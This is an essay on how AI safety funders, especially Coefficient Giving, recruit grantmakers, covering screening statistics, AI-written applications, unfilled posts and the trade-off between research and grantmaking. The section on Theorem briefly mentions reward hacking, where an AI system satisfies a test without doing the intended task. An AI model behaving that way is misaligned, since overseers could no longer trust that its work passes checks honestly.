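Suppose that 30 of 1,500 applicants are suitable, and that an excellent test passes 80% of the suitable applicants and only 5% of the others. It passes 24 of the 30 suitable applicants, but also about 74 of the 1,470 unsuitable ones. Only about a quarter of the 98 people who pass are suitable, because so many of the applicants were unsuitable to begin with.

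A second stage helps, but how much depends on whether it catches the first stage's mistakes. In each case below, it again passes 80% of the suitable people.

| Unsuitable people passing the second stage | Suitable people left | Unsuitable people left | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4 | 84% |
| 20% | 19 | 15 | 57% |
| 50% | 19 | 37 | 34% |

The first row applies only if errors in the two stages are unrelated. That is unlikely if both are written exercises, since a fluent writer with poor judgment might pass both, so the last row is more realistic for two similar tests. An interview about how the candidate handled a real disagreement, or a call to a former manager, should work better than a second similar test because it provides different evidence.

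In all three cases, the process also rejects 11 of the 30 suitable people. *Hiring*, an EA Forum post, argues that organizations in this community probably reject too many good candidates. It says this would be especially harmful because they recruit from a small pool and often believe that the best person would achieve far more than an average one. Hunt would rather lose a good candidate than hire without enough information. That makes sense if a bad hire does a lot of damage, but less so if suitable people are as rare as funders say and a manager can correct a new grantmaker's mistakes before any money goes out.

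Giving every applicant the full work test would be impractical. If 1,500 applicants each spent seven hours on it, the total would be 10,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Funders therefore need a shorter first stage, but it may reject good people almost at random.

Mieux Donner, a small French charity that encourages people to give to effective causes, published unusually complete figures from its own 2026 round in Mieux Donner's *From job posting to hire*:

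| Stage | Entered | Passed | Staff time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | 424 | 189 | about 5 minutes |
| Practical exercises | 163 | 27 | about 7 minutes |
| Working session with the director | 27 | 9 | about 70 minutes |
| Final interview | 9 | 4 | about 70 minutes for each of two interviewers |

The charity hired three of the four finalists, and the round took about 160 hours of staff time. Scores on the written application were almost unrelated to performance on the practical exercises. This is weaker evidence against the application than it seems, because only people with good enough applications did the exercises, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. But Mieux Donner's form passed 45% of applicants, and if a form with that pass rate had no predictive value, only 13 or 14 of the 30 suitable people in the example would reach the test.

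Mieux Donner concluded that a realistic task was the best predictor available. Its evidence is that the task eliminated the largest share of the people who took it, and that results on it matched the charity's later decisions. The charity can't yet know how well the people it hired will perform, let alone how well those it rejected would have performed.

### Applications written and read by AI

Employers used to learn something from written applications because good ones took effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small projects. Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Later, employers' preference for tailored proposals fell sharply. In a simulated market where written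 applications revealed nothing about ability, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often.

In April 2023, the same site gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, which are based on past work on the site, and this may have made it harder for newcomers to get started.

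Short bids for web design are very different from applications for a job giving away millions of dollars, and both studies use data from one site. Still, a funder that can no longer trust good prose could easily react in the same way, by relying more on referrals and previous work in AI safety. People from other fields would then find it even harder to get hired.

Zealley says that language models have made writing skill harder to assess, so Coefficient Giving's recruiting team is designing tests around judgment in complex situations and experimenting with video. The charity Mieux Donner first gives its questions to the leading models and sets its scale so that a typical ChatGPT answer scores about 5 out of 10. Candidates may use AI, but they have to add something to its answers to pass. About one in six applications showed signs of unedited AI text. Before publishing its account, the charity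 found that the newest models had mastered some questions it had relied on, and it now recommends testing the questions again the day before a round opens.

A test that candidates complete at home over several weeks is especially vulnerable to this problem. Interviewers could address it by discussing the finished work with the candidate, changing an important fact and asking whether the recommendation still holds. Coefficient Giving already gives some late-stage candidates a partly or fully in-person test.

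Funders also use AI to read applications. In the November round, Coefficient Giving said that it might use AI in the initial screening and that candidates could opt out by email. In spring, it added that this could include checking whether applicants had used AI to draft their answers. It promised in both rounds that humans would make the decisions. Detection is risky because a false positive could get an honest applicant rejected, and Cui and colleagues describe the available tools as unreliable. Anthropic is more relaxed about applicants using AI, and its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages candidates to refine their applications with Claude.

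AI screening can favor résumés written by the same model that does the screening. In simulations for *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), each of three language models chose from a mix of human-written résumés and versions it had written itself. Depending on the type of job, the models were 23% to 60% more likely to shortlist candidates with the AI versions. These were older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently. A funder could check for this bias by giving its screening model the same application in several styles.

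### Complaints about time and criteria

Applicants often object to how much work hiring processes require. One EA Forum post is titled *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor*. In reply, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement, wrote that it uses trial tasks because it believes they predict performance better than résumés or interviews, and that it offers to pay for longer tasks wherever the law allows. Coefficient Giving also pays for its work tests, so the complaint about free labor could apply only to its application forms and any short assignments that come with them.

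Paid tests still take up candidates' time. If 100 candidates each spend seven hours on a test, that is 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. In a technical round, much of that time would otherwise go to safety research.

Like Scott Alexander, a commenter called AnonSoothsayer objected to broad appeals and asked why advertisements urge people who doubt their suitability to apply anyway, as both of Coefficient Giving's did. The funder's reason is that strict requirements can put off capable people. In the screening example, 1,000 more unsuitable applicants would add 50 people to those who pass the first test and lower their suitable share from 25% to 16%. Five more suitable applicants would add four good candidates. An open invitation might therefore be worthwhile for the funder even though it wastes the time of nearly everyone who accepts it.

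AnonSoothsayer also suspected that "fit for the role" hid arbitrary choices. Funders can reduce that risk by writing down what a good answer looks like before they read any. Mieux Donner did this for each score, and when it regraded five applications a month later without looking at the first results, the scores hardly changed. Five applications is a small sample, though, and graders can be consistent and still look for the wrong things.

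Coefficient Giving acknowledged in its 2023 round that applicants request more feedback more often than anything else, but it promised individual comments only to people it rejected after the final interview. In its November 2025 round, it ruled out feedback during the early stages, including on work tests, for lack of time. Mieux Donner sent comments on each exercise and found that this took one or two minutes more per person than sending a standard rejection or not replying, because it had already scored the exercises. For 1,500 applicants, that would add 25 to 50 hours. Useful comments on a seven-hour test would take longer, but far fewer people reach that stage.

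## Why hiring rounds end with posts unfilled

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer new grantmakers than it planned. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, the funder usually hires one fewer grantmaker, because it often has no runner-up it wants to hire. Outsiders find this hard to reconcile with the number of applicants, and several suspect the funder is too picky.

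### The record since 2022

Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson led technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before leaving to do more direct work. From late 2022 until autumn 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only person there whose main job was funding technical research. She spent her first months on applicants who had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. She also held off on an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications.

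Muehlhauser's governance team stayed small for a different reason. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, he said he had been unsure of his strategy for several years and thought it risky to hire people into jobs that might disappear. He called this a mistake and wished he had started growing the team by 2021. Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell eventually joined his team through private hiring rounds, and one person, Max Nadeau, joined Cotra the same way.

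The first big public round opened in September 2023, with more than 20 roles across the teams working on global catastrophic risks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the funder had nearly doubled in size in 2022 and had already added more than 30 people in 2023. But about two weeks before the deadline, Cotra's team had only around 50 applicants and Muehlhauser's around 100.

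During the same session, Open Philanthropy grantmaker Eli Rose said that some earlier rounds had ended with no hires. In rounds Rose had worked on, the team often wouldn't have hired anyone without the top one to three candidates. Muehlhauser had run about four rounds and thought each would have produced far fewer hires, or none, without its top few applicants.

In 2024 the funder searched for a senior outsider with extensive technical experience to take over from Cotra, but didn't find one. Peter Favaloro, who already worked there, took the job late that year. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that spending on technical safety had been too slow and that the funder was now trying to catch up. He blamed this only partly on the difficulty of making qualified senior hires. The funder had also been disappointed by the results of past technical grants and doubted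 that the work was worth more money, and Berger thought it had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

Jake Mendel received his offer at about the same time. He recalls in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the funder told him he was the only candidate still under consideration. A year later his team wanted three or four more grantmakers, and he thought it far from obvious that it would find them. The deadline in his post was a week later than the one in the job advertisement, so the funder may have extended that round.

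In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists, with a deadline of May 17. Muehlhauser announced a one-week extension because of "insufficient applications", and the round eventually received over 1,500.

| Round | People wanted | Applications | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private rounds, 2022–23 | not published | not published | 4 hires on the two AI teams |
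| Public round, autumn 2023 | over 20, all catastrophic risks | about 150 for the two AI teams, before the late rush | no total published |
| Senior technical search, 2024 | 1 | not published | nobody; an insider took the job |
| Technical round, late 2025 | 3–4 | not published | no total published |
| Spring round, 2026 | 10 or more, five teams | over 1,500 | no total published |

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have said how many people it hired in any of the three public rounds, which makes its claim about unfilled posts hard to check. Start dates give a few hints. The funder had planned to make one round's offers in February 2026, so Matt MacDermott and Aidan Ewart, who joined the technical team in January, probably came by another route or received early offers. Erin Robertson's arrival in May fits the timetable better.

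Coefficient Giving reported in March 2024 that its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff running those programs had only doubled. Berger concluded that the funder had hired too slowly. Hazell compared archived lists of the team and estimated that program staff grew by another factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Staff grew roughly 25% to 35% a year in both periods, so the hiring push that began in 2023 raised the growth rate only a little, if at all.

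Coefficient Giving as a whole grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 in 2024, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) set a target of about 70 new staff for 2026. It evidently knows how to recruit, so its trouble seems to be with hiring particular kinds of people.

### Where grantmakers go when they leave

Some of the people it hired have since left. In 2024 Cotra stopped technical grantmaking to track AI capabilities, and in 2025 she left the organization, as did Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith. All three had worked mainly on broad questions of AI strategy. Berger was sad to lose them but thought it a good sign that people could now do this work at research organizations such as Forethought and METR.

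In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2026, Cotra said that her drive to get to the bottom of a question was "an uneasy fit with grantmaking". She said that if she were starting over, she would probably train in safety research and try to join a research group. She also compared running her grant program to running a small startup in which the organization invested money but not necessarily much attention. She had preferred advising the organization's leaders. A funder could address the lack of attention, but probably not the wish for depth.

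Dewey and Olsson left grantmaking, but other departures moved people between funders. Hazell left Coefficient Giving in early 2026 for the Astralis Foundation, where he works on grantmaking strategy. Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had hired away Jacob Trefethen, who worked on health research, to lead its funding of AI for preventing and treating disease. When someone like Hazell changes employer, Coefficient Giving has a post to fill, but AI safety has as many grantmakers as before. The field may gain if the person brings a decade-old funder's habits to a new one.

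### Which explanations fit

A lack of qualified applicants explains fairly well why technical posts go unfilled. Rose expected those roles to attract far fewer people than similar research jobs at AI companies, partly because the funder couldn't compete on salary and partly because fewer suitable people had the jobs in mind. The funder responded in 2023 by moderately raising the pay it advertised for technical associates. A year later it was down to one candidate for Mendel's job, so the raise evidently wasn't enough. Berger wrote in March 2026 that some of the people he was recruiting could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies and thought safety work there was about as valuable as grantmaking. He was considering better pay but ruled out matching what the companies paid.

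Many researchers also don't want to stop doing research, whatever the pay. Mendel said so while he was recruiting, but a critic of the funder reported much the same thing in a comment on his post. The critic had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people to hire, and many of them were unwilling to give up research or their other roles entirely. The careers of Dewey, Olsson and Cotra also suggest this reluctance. It doesn't help explain why a team would struggle to fill generalist or policy jobs, which don't require researchers.

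For those jobs, a shortage of managers is a more convincing explanation. Muehlhauser gave it as the reason his team couldn't hire more people early in their careers. In a separate advertisement for up to four senior generalists, Coefficient Giving called leadership capacity an increasingly important constraint on its work on catastrophic risks. Berger was already worried in 2024 that new hires would be too junior. Until that January, the four most senior people running these programs had all been there for at least five years, and he thought the funder had been weak at giving others a chance to lead.

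This shortage perpetuates itself, because when a search for a senior person fails, nobody is available to train juniors, and with fewer juniors the funder has fewer people to promote a few years later. Robi Rahman, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, suggested hiring more managers, which the funder tried to do for the technical team in its 2024 search. Promoting insiders seems to have worked better. Favaloro is one example, and another is Emily Oehlsen, who joined in 2021 without a team to manage and now oversees all the funder's work on catastrophic risks.

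Hazell suggests that funders are also cautious because grantmakers influence large sums. A research manager can review a junior colleague's paper before anyone else relies on it. A grantmaker's judgment is harder for a busy manager to check, and a mistake can cost more, so funders are slow to hire and slow to give new people full autonomy. This is plausible, but people who work at Coefficient Giving describe more autonomy than this suggests. Mendel was trusted to act on his own views much more than he expected, and Muehlhauser's junior hires were moving large sums within 18 months. Reluctance to delegate may make the funder choosy about whom it hires, but it doesn't seem to hold people back much once they are hired.

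The funder has probably lost some candidates to slow procedures, since the process often took two to three months in 2023 and still took about three in the technical round. But the longest delays came before rounds opened. Muehlhauser waited until 2022 to recruit when he should have begun by 2021. The funder recognized early that protecting AI models from theft was important, yet by March 2025 nobody had clearly been in charge of that work for years. Berger also admits he nearly missed hiring Howie Lempel, who later ran the catastrophic risk teams for a time, because he had no suitable post to advertise. Muehlhauser happened to hear that Lempel was thinking about his next job. Hazell also thinks the funder has "probably just straight up made mistakes" by hiring too slowly.

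Coefficient Giving has since tried to speed this up. It keeps a form open for people who want to work there, pays $5,000 for a successful referral and sometimes creates a role for a strong candidate. It has also advertised for several recruiters, some of whom would look for founders of new projects. These measures should help it find people sooner, but they won't fill a post if it decides that the people it finds aren't good enough.

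### How a round can have 1,500 applicants and too few hires

The spring round had up to 150 applicants for each advertised post, but a funder with a fixed hiring bar hires only the people it believes will do the job well. If it wants to hire ten people, it may find fewer than ten who meet that bar.

Suppose 15 of the 1,500 applicants were good enough. If the funder used two stages of testing and each passed 80% of the good candidates, about ten would pass both. If a quarter of those then took other jobs or turned down the offer, about seven would remain for ten posts. Some of the seven might also have the wrong skills. The funder wanted a China specialist and an information security expert as well as generalists, and an extra generalist, however good, can't fill either specialist post. A round with 1,500 applicants could therefore reject more than 99% of them and still end with three or more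 posts empty.

These numbers are invented. With 40 good applicants, the same process would have yielded about 19 people, nearly twice as many as the funder needed. So we can't tell from the total whether there is a shortage. Only the funder knows how many candidates came close to being hired and why it turned them down.

The funder's own messages have made people suspicious. In May it extended the deadline because of "insufficient" applications, and in June it told unsuccessful candidates that it had received too many to advance more than a fraction. Both statements could be true, because many people apply on the last day and "insufficient" may have meant too few good applications. AnonSoothsayer, who had also objected to the broad appeals for applicants, doubted this and suspected that the funder wanted more applicants to make its acceptance rate look more impressive. There is no evidence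 for that motive, but the funder could make its statements easier to believe by publishing how many people reached the final stage of each round, how many received offers and how many accepted.

### The case against the bar

Critics argue that if an unfilled post leaves tens of millions of dollars unspent during an emergency, a slightly weaker grantmaker must be better than none. Rahman asked why the funder didn't make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes does, but that it won't hire anyone below its bar for overall fit. He said it has several reasons for keeping the bar high, but named only one, that managers' time is scarce and valuable.

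Another commenter thought this far too weak a reason to leave millions unspent for a year. They feared that the funder's leaders were vain about their colleagues and had set the bar unproductively high so they could belong to a "talent-dense" organization, a phrase from Muehlhauser's advertisement. AnonSoothsayer found it hard to believe that each post attracted fewer than ten qualified people. If even one qualified person applied and the funder left the job empty over some subjective idea of fit, they argued, it could not claim a shortage of talent. VeryJerry, another commenter, proposed keeping rounds open longer, or setting a lower bar and choosing at random among everyone who clears it.

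Some of the funder's own staff partly agree. In 2023, Rose tentatively guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high. Mendel expected the technical team to lower its bar slightly and allowed that the team might be making the wrong trade-off. He thought lowering the bar a lot would do diffuse long-term harm, which he didn't describe. Rose gave a more specific reason for a high bar, arguing that a team unsure of its strategy needs people with a wide range of skills because it can't hire someone for a narrow task that may soon disappear.

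Scott Alexander thought that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, who have included Alexander, spend a month or two giving millions to such groups because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that either this works, and Coefficient Giving could do it too without rare talent, or it does harm and the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

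Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organizations but gave several reasons why a good one might still lack money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Its next project may be useful but fall below the funding bar. It may have found a use for more money only after its last grant, or it may be waiting for a grantmaker to look at its renewal. A larger staff would help with the last two problems but not the first two. Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

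His better answer to Alexander was that the new hires, at least on his own team, would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking rather than on judging applications. This resolves Alexander's puzzle, because short-term evaluators can be good at judging applications, which is easier than the job Coefficient Giving is advertising. But it also narrows the original appeal, because the shortage is of people who can create good projects. The funder could presumably find more people to evaluate proposals if it advertised that job separately.

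Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 made grants, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organization had about ten people, each grantmaker would be responsible for fewer than three organizations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants, which would make the load lighter still. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the relevant number was how many people could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and thought that if there was more money than projects, that might be a reason for grantmakers to run projects themselves.

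Grantmakers' workloads vary widely around the average. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, totaling $157 million, and its technical team had three grant investigators that November. Even if colleagues on other teams handled a third of the grants, each investigator would have had about 45. Abramovitch's claim may therefore hold for the field as a whole but not for the team that was hiring.

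Aaron Scher asked what evidence would show that a funder needs more grantmakers, given that almost every organization thinks it needs more staff. He reasoned that if money and strong applicants were both plentiful, existing grantmakers could approve proposals quickly. He thought the actual situation was closer to plenty of money and few strong applicants, so extra grantmakers would have little to evaluate. More staff would then help only if grantmakers can create good projects. He expected that to be very hard and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Berger says that many of the funder's best grants began with recruiting a founder or effectively incubating an organization, but this is a general impression, and he doesn't compare the projects that succeeded with the searches that led nowhere. Scher's doubt is reasonable until the funder publishes such a comparison.

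### When a doubtful candidate is worth hiring

Much of this dispute turns on how much damage a bad hire does. Suppose a good hire is worth $3 million to the funder's goals, a bad one costs $2 million, and managing either of them costs $0.3 million. If *p* is the probability that a candidate turns out to be good, hiring is worthwhile when

3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) − 0.3 > 0

This simplifies to 5*p* > 2.3, so the funder should hire anyone with more than a 46% chance of being a good hire. If a colleague reviews the new person's recommendations and catches most of the mistakes, a bad hire might cost only $0.5 million, which would lower the threshold to about 23%.

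The figures are only illustrations, but $3 million is not absurd. A new grantmaker might move $30 million in the first year. If an empty post delayed that money by a year, and a year's delay destroyed a tenth of its value, the loss would be $3 million. Other assumptions give quite different thresholds:

| Assumptions | Good hire is worth | Bad hire costs | Management costs | Hire if the chance of success exceeds |
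|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3 million | $2 million | $0.3 million | 46% |
| Review catches most mistakes | $3 million | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | 23% |
| Review also doubles the management cost | $3 million | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | 31% |
| No extra review, but managers are very scarce | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million | 60% |
| A good hire is worth much more | $10 million | $2 million | $0.3 million | 19% |

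Muehlhauser's reason for a high bar is therefore stronger than his critics allow. If his managers' time is valuable enough, it can raise the threshold from 46% to 60% on its own. But he also told readers that his next hires would be among the most valuable people in AI safety, and the more money a good grantmaker would move to excellent projects, the lower the bar should be. To defend a high bar despite this, he would need to think that bad hires do great damage or that his tests already separate good candidates from bad ones with little error.

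In the earlier screening example, about 25% of the people who passed one excellent test were suitable, as were 34% of those who also passed a second, similar test. A funder that requires a 46% chance of suitability would reject the typical candidate who passed both. If better supervision lowered that threshold to 23%, the funder would hire someone who had passed only the first. Better supervision could therefore fill posts that no amount of extra advertising would fill, as long as the funder has someone to do the supervising.

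The calculation leaves out one drawback of hiring the runner-up. If a team can manage only one more person, hiring a doubtful candidate in June may mean turning away an excellent one in September. This would matter a lot if excellent candidates turned up often, but the funder says they are rare, so waiting for one will usually mean a long vacancy.

A funder could test its hiring bar by checking how the hires it was least sure about turned out. With a threshold of 46%, slightly more than half of the candidates at the threshold should disappoint. If almost all of them did well, the bar was too high. Coefficient Giving likes to cite the example of Lewis Bollard. In 2015 it worried publicly that Bollard, only a couple of years out of law school, lacked the experience to run its farm animal program, but he became one of its most successful grantmakers. One success picked out afterward doesn't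 show that the bar was too high, but Coefficient Giving must have records of its other doubtful hires, and of people it rejected who later did well elsewhere.

### Getting more from each grantmaker

A commenter called Buhl asked why the funder didn't lower its standard of rigor instead of hiring more people, since grantmakers seemed from outside to spend a lot of time forming detailed views of each grant. Hazell replied in June 2026 that AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

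Coefficient Giving's technical team began speeding up its grantmaking in 2025, when it simplified approval for grants under its main call for proposals. In spring 2026, two of Oehlsen's colleagues led a wider project to speed up grantmaking. By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened investigations, moved to a single approver for typical grants, and cut other steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. It is also making larger grants. More than half of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

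If ten grantmakers cut the time they spend on each grant by a quarter, they can handle as many grants as 13 could before. The funder immediately gets the equivalent of three new people without recruiting, testing or managing anyone. Making larger grants also lets the same staff give out more money, since doubling the size of a grant rarely doubles the work.

Some of that gain comes from weakening safety checks. A shorter investigation may miss a weak board or an exaggerated result, and a single approver has to catch whatever the investigator overlooked. Faster approval also makes doubtful candidates riskier to hire. If lighter review raises the cost of a bad hire from $0.5 million to $1 million, the threshold in the example rises from 23% to about 33%. A funder could avoid this by keeping closer review for new grantmakers and giving experienced ones more freedom.

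These changes make it harder to believe that an unfilled post simply leaves money idle. Muehlhauser wrote in May that when the funder hires one person fewer, the millions that person would have moved usually sit in an account for another year. Yet the funder committed $352 million in August, when few if any of the spring round's hires can have started work, since applications closed only in late May. Existing staff must have done nearly all of the investigating. Berger warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but it is now on course to almost triple.

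The total therefore depends on grant size and procedure as well as headcount, and a funder in a hurry can raise it without hiring. An empty post changes which projects get the money. Large grants to people the funder already trusts can go ahead without a new grantmaker. But when Hazell worked there, the staff rejected some promising proposals, or left them in the queue too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. They also left many ideas for new projects largely unexplored. Oehlsen likewise wrote in September that the faster process alone would not keep up with her plans.

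Information security shows how an area can suffer while the total rises. Berger said in 2025 that Coefficient Giving had been too slow to hire dedicated staff for it. By then the funder had made a number of grants in the area, but a year later it was still advertising for a specialist. Without one, it can miss the best security projects even if it spends its whole budget.

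## Deciding whether a researcher should become a grantmaker

If a security researcher took that specialist's job, Coefficient Giving could find better security projects, but the field would lose some of their research. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how valuable the research was and how many of the new grants would have gone ahead anyway.

### The case for switching

Hazell recommends that people considering grantmaking do a rough calculation. They should estimate what they could achieve with $10 million to $30 million and a year to think up projects, vet founders and launch calls for proposals, subtract something for grants that other people would have made, and compare the result with a year of their own research or policy work. Hazell says the answer isn't always obvious. He believes most people in AI safety should keep doing direct work, such as research, advocacy or founding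 organizations, but that people who know the field well underrate grantmaking.

If a researcher costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 researchers for a year and $30 million pays for 120. Grantmakers deserve credit only for how they change where and when the money goes, so the subtraction in Hazell's exercise matters more than the starting sum, however small one person's research looks beside that sum.

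Theorem is the best-documented example of such a difference. Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing time, and Jake Mendel's encouragement turned the request into a $1 million grant and then a company. VentureBeat reported that Theorem raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, when it had four employees. Its method had found a bug that testing at Anthropic missed. Gross already had an MIT doctorate and had worked on verified cryptography for years, so he might have started something similar eventually, though the founders doubt it would have been as ambitious.

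The safety value is also uncertain. Mendel hoped that formal verification would help defenders against hackers and reduce reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies a test without doing the intended task. One of Theorem's customers has deployed 16,000 lines of generated code without manual review. If the automated checks are sound, this is an advance in overseeing AI, but it also removes a reason for companies to slow down.

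Commenting on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a fellow grantmaker went further than Mendel and wrote that he had obviously had far more impact on interpretability and theory than he would have had by working on them directly. He had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The claim is plausible even if most of the projects would have happened without him. If he funded 24 projects and only six depended on him, each of those six would need to be worth just over a sixth of the research he would have done himself for his grantmaking to have had more impact. But the colleague didn't estimate what Mendel would have discovered if he had stayed at Apollo Research, and nobody can observe that.

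Sophie Kim argues that a few researchers produce most of the important results, and that many of the others would therefore achieve much more by directing tens of millions of dollars than by writing another paper.

Most of these accounts come from people who were recruiting grantmakers or otherwise want more of them. They know the job better than outsiders do, but researchers who were glad they turned it down have no reason to write a recruiting post.

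### Calculating the gain and the cost

People sometimes compare the tens of millions a grantmaker would move with the salary, which is a few hundred thousand at most. But most of the money would reach somebody eventually, and what the field gives up is the research rather than the salary. A better comparison uses these two quantities:

gain = grants per year × counterfactual share × value lost per dollar by a year's delay

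cost = value of the research forgone − value of what a replacement would do

The counterfactual share is the part of the grants that would not have been made, or not as soon, without this person. The person's grantmaking and research are easier to compare if both are measured in ordinary grant dollars. Research is worth $1 million on this measure if it achieves as much as $1 million of grants that are just good enough to fund. If a typical grant-funded researcher costs $250,000 a year, that is as much as four of them achieve in a year.

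Suppose a new grantmaker handles $30 million a year, half of it would otherwise have been granted a year later, and the delay would have destroyed 20% of that half's value. The gain from hiring them is 30 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $3 million. If only 10% would have been delayed, the gain is $0.6 million. If their research would have been worth $1 million more than a replacement's, grantmaking is the better choice only when more than 1 ÷ (30 × 0.2), or about 17%, of the money would have been delayed. These figures are illustrative, but they show that someone who moves $30 million a year can still achieve less than they would have in research.

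The 20% loss depends on how soon people expect AI to transform the world. If safety work will be useful only for the next five years, starting a year late loses about a fifth of that time. With ten years, the loss is 10% and the break-even share rises to 33%. With two years, the loss is 50% and the break-even share falls to 7%. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have a stronger reason to take the job, as long as their grants can produce results in time. In her September announcement for Coefficient Giving, Emily Oehlsen said her forecasts had shortened, though she was uncertain about them.

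### How many grants depend on the new person

The counterfactual share is much harder to estimate, and it probably differs a lot between kinds of grants. A first-year portfolio might look like this:

| Kind of grant | Amount | Share that depends on the new grantmaker | Amount that depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals of strong organizations | $20 million | 5% | $1 million |
| New proposals from applicants | $8 million | 50% | $4 million |
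| Projects the grantmaker started | $2 million | 100% | $2 million |
| Total | $30 million | 23% | $7 million |

If delay causes a 20% loss, the gain is $1.4 million. Renewals make up two-thirds of the money but only a seventh of the effect. Redwood Research, for example, was an established grantee, and Coefficient Giving would surely have found someone to handle its $70 million renewal.

Favaloro, who leads the technical team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the team's grants over the previous year or two. But when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If good projects were scarce, a new grantmaker who only evaluated applications would have had a low counterfactual share.

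Hazell disagrees that excellent grants get made whoever is in the job. A grant may look obvious to someone who has spent months in an area, but the executive who approves it has many other responsibilities and needs someone informed to argue for it. This argument was stronger before Coefficient Giving simplified its approvals. It still applies to areas that no one on the staff understands, so a specialist in a neglected subject could have a much higher share than another generalist.

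The formula also treats every missed grant as a grant made a year later, but some projects would never exist without the grantmaker. The loss is then the difference in value between the project and whatever else the money would have funded. Suppose a new organization receives $2 million and achieves three times as much per dollar as an ordinary grant, which adds $4 million of value. If a year of searching has a one-in-four chance of producing that organization, the search is worth $1 million. If the chance is one in ten, the search is worth $0.4 million. For the grantmaker with a 10% share on other grants, that plus the $0.6 million from those grants just equals the $1 million the field loses in research.

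Some grants do harm, and speeding those up makes things worse. The commenter Ebenezer Dukakis thought Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. A researcher should therefore not count all the money they would speed up as a benefit of becoming a grantmaker.

### Which researchers should stay

Suppose ten researchers together produce research worth $10 million a year. One produces $6 million of it, and the other nine produce about $0.44 million each. If nobody would replace them, any of the nine would do more good as a grantmaker if their counterfactual share were above 7%. The most productive researcher would break even only if every dollar of the $30 million depended on them. This supports Kim's view about many researchers, but one bad choice could lose more value than several good ones add.

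Funders may be especially likely to hire people who would be unusually productive researchers. Coefficient Giving's technical team looks for people who could succeed in research, and Marcus Abramovitch speculates that grantmakers are more talented than the average person they fund. If he is right, the field loses more than an average researcher's output when someone leaves research to become a grantmaker. But the two jobs require somewhat different skills. The ideal recruit would be unusually good at judging and improving other people's research while being only moderately productive alone.

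People early in their careers often don't know which group they belong to. Until they find out, each of the ten should value their research at the average of $1 million, which gives a break-even share of 17% rather than 7%. They might learn more by staying in research for another year or two, and could still switch later. But funders want people in place before the first large block of Anthropic shares becomes available in 2027.

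The loss to research depends on the replacement as well as the researcher. If someone doing work worth $1 million leaves a popular lab and the next hire does 70% as well, the field loses $0.3 million and the break-even share is 5%. Senior people are harder to replace. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many of them need supervision. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that the shortage of experienced researchers makes organizations extremely selective about juniors, since they can take only those who need little guidance. Research managers seem especially hard to find, even though they don't have to be outstanding researchers.

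That evidence comes from interviews and impressions rather than a count of unfilled supervisory posts, but when a supervisor leaves, the field clearly loses more than the papers they would have written. Suppose a senior researcher's own work is worth $1 million and their guidance adds $0.25 million to the value of each of four juniors' work. If nobody can take over either task, the field loses $2 million and the break-even share doubles to 33%. An AI governance grantmaker interviewed in spring 2026 thought the opportunity cost of moving an effective senior person into grantmaking was usually huge and might outweigh the benefit. This grantmaker had entered the profession early in their career, so they may have been sympathetic to hiring juniors instead.

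### Where the funded people come from

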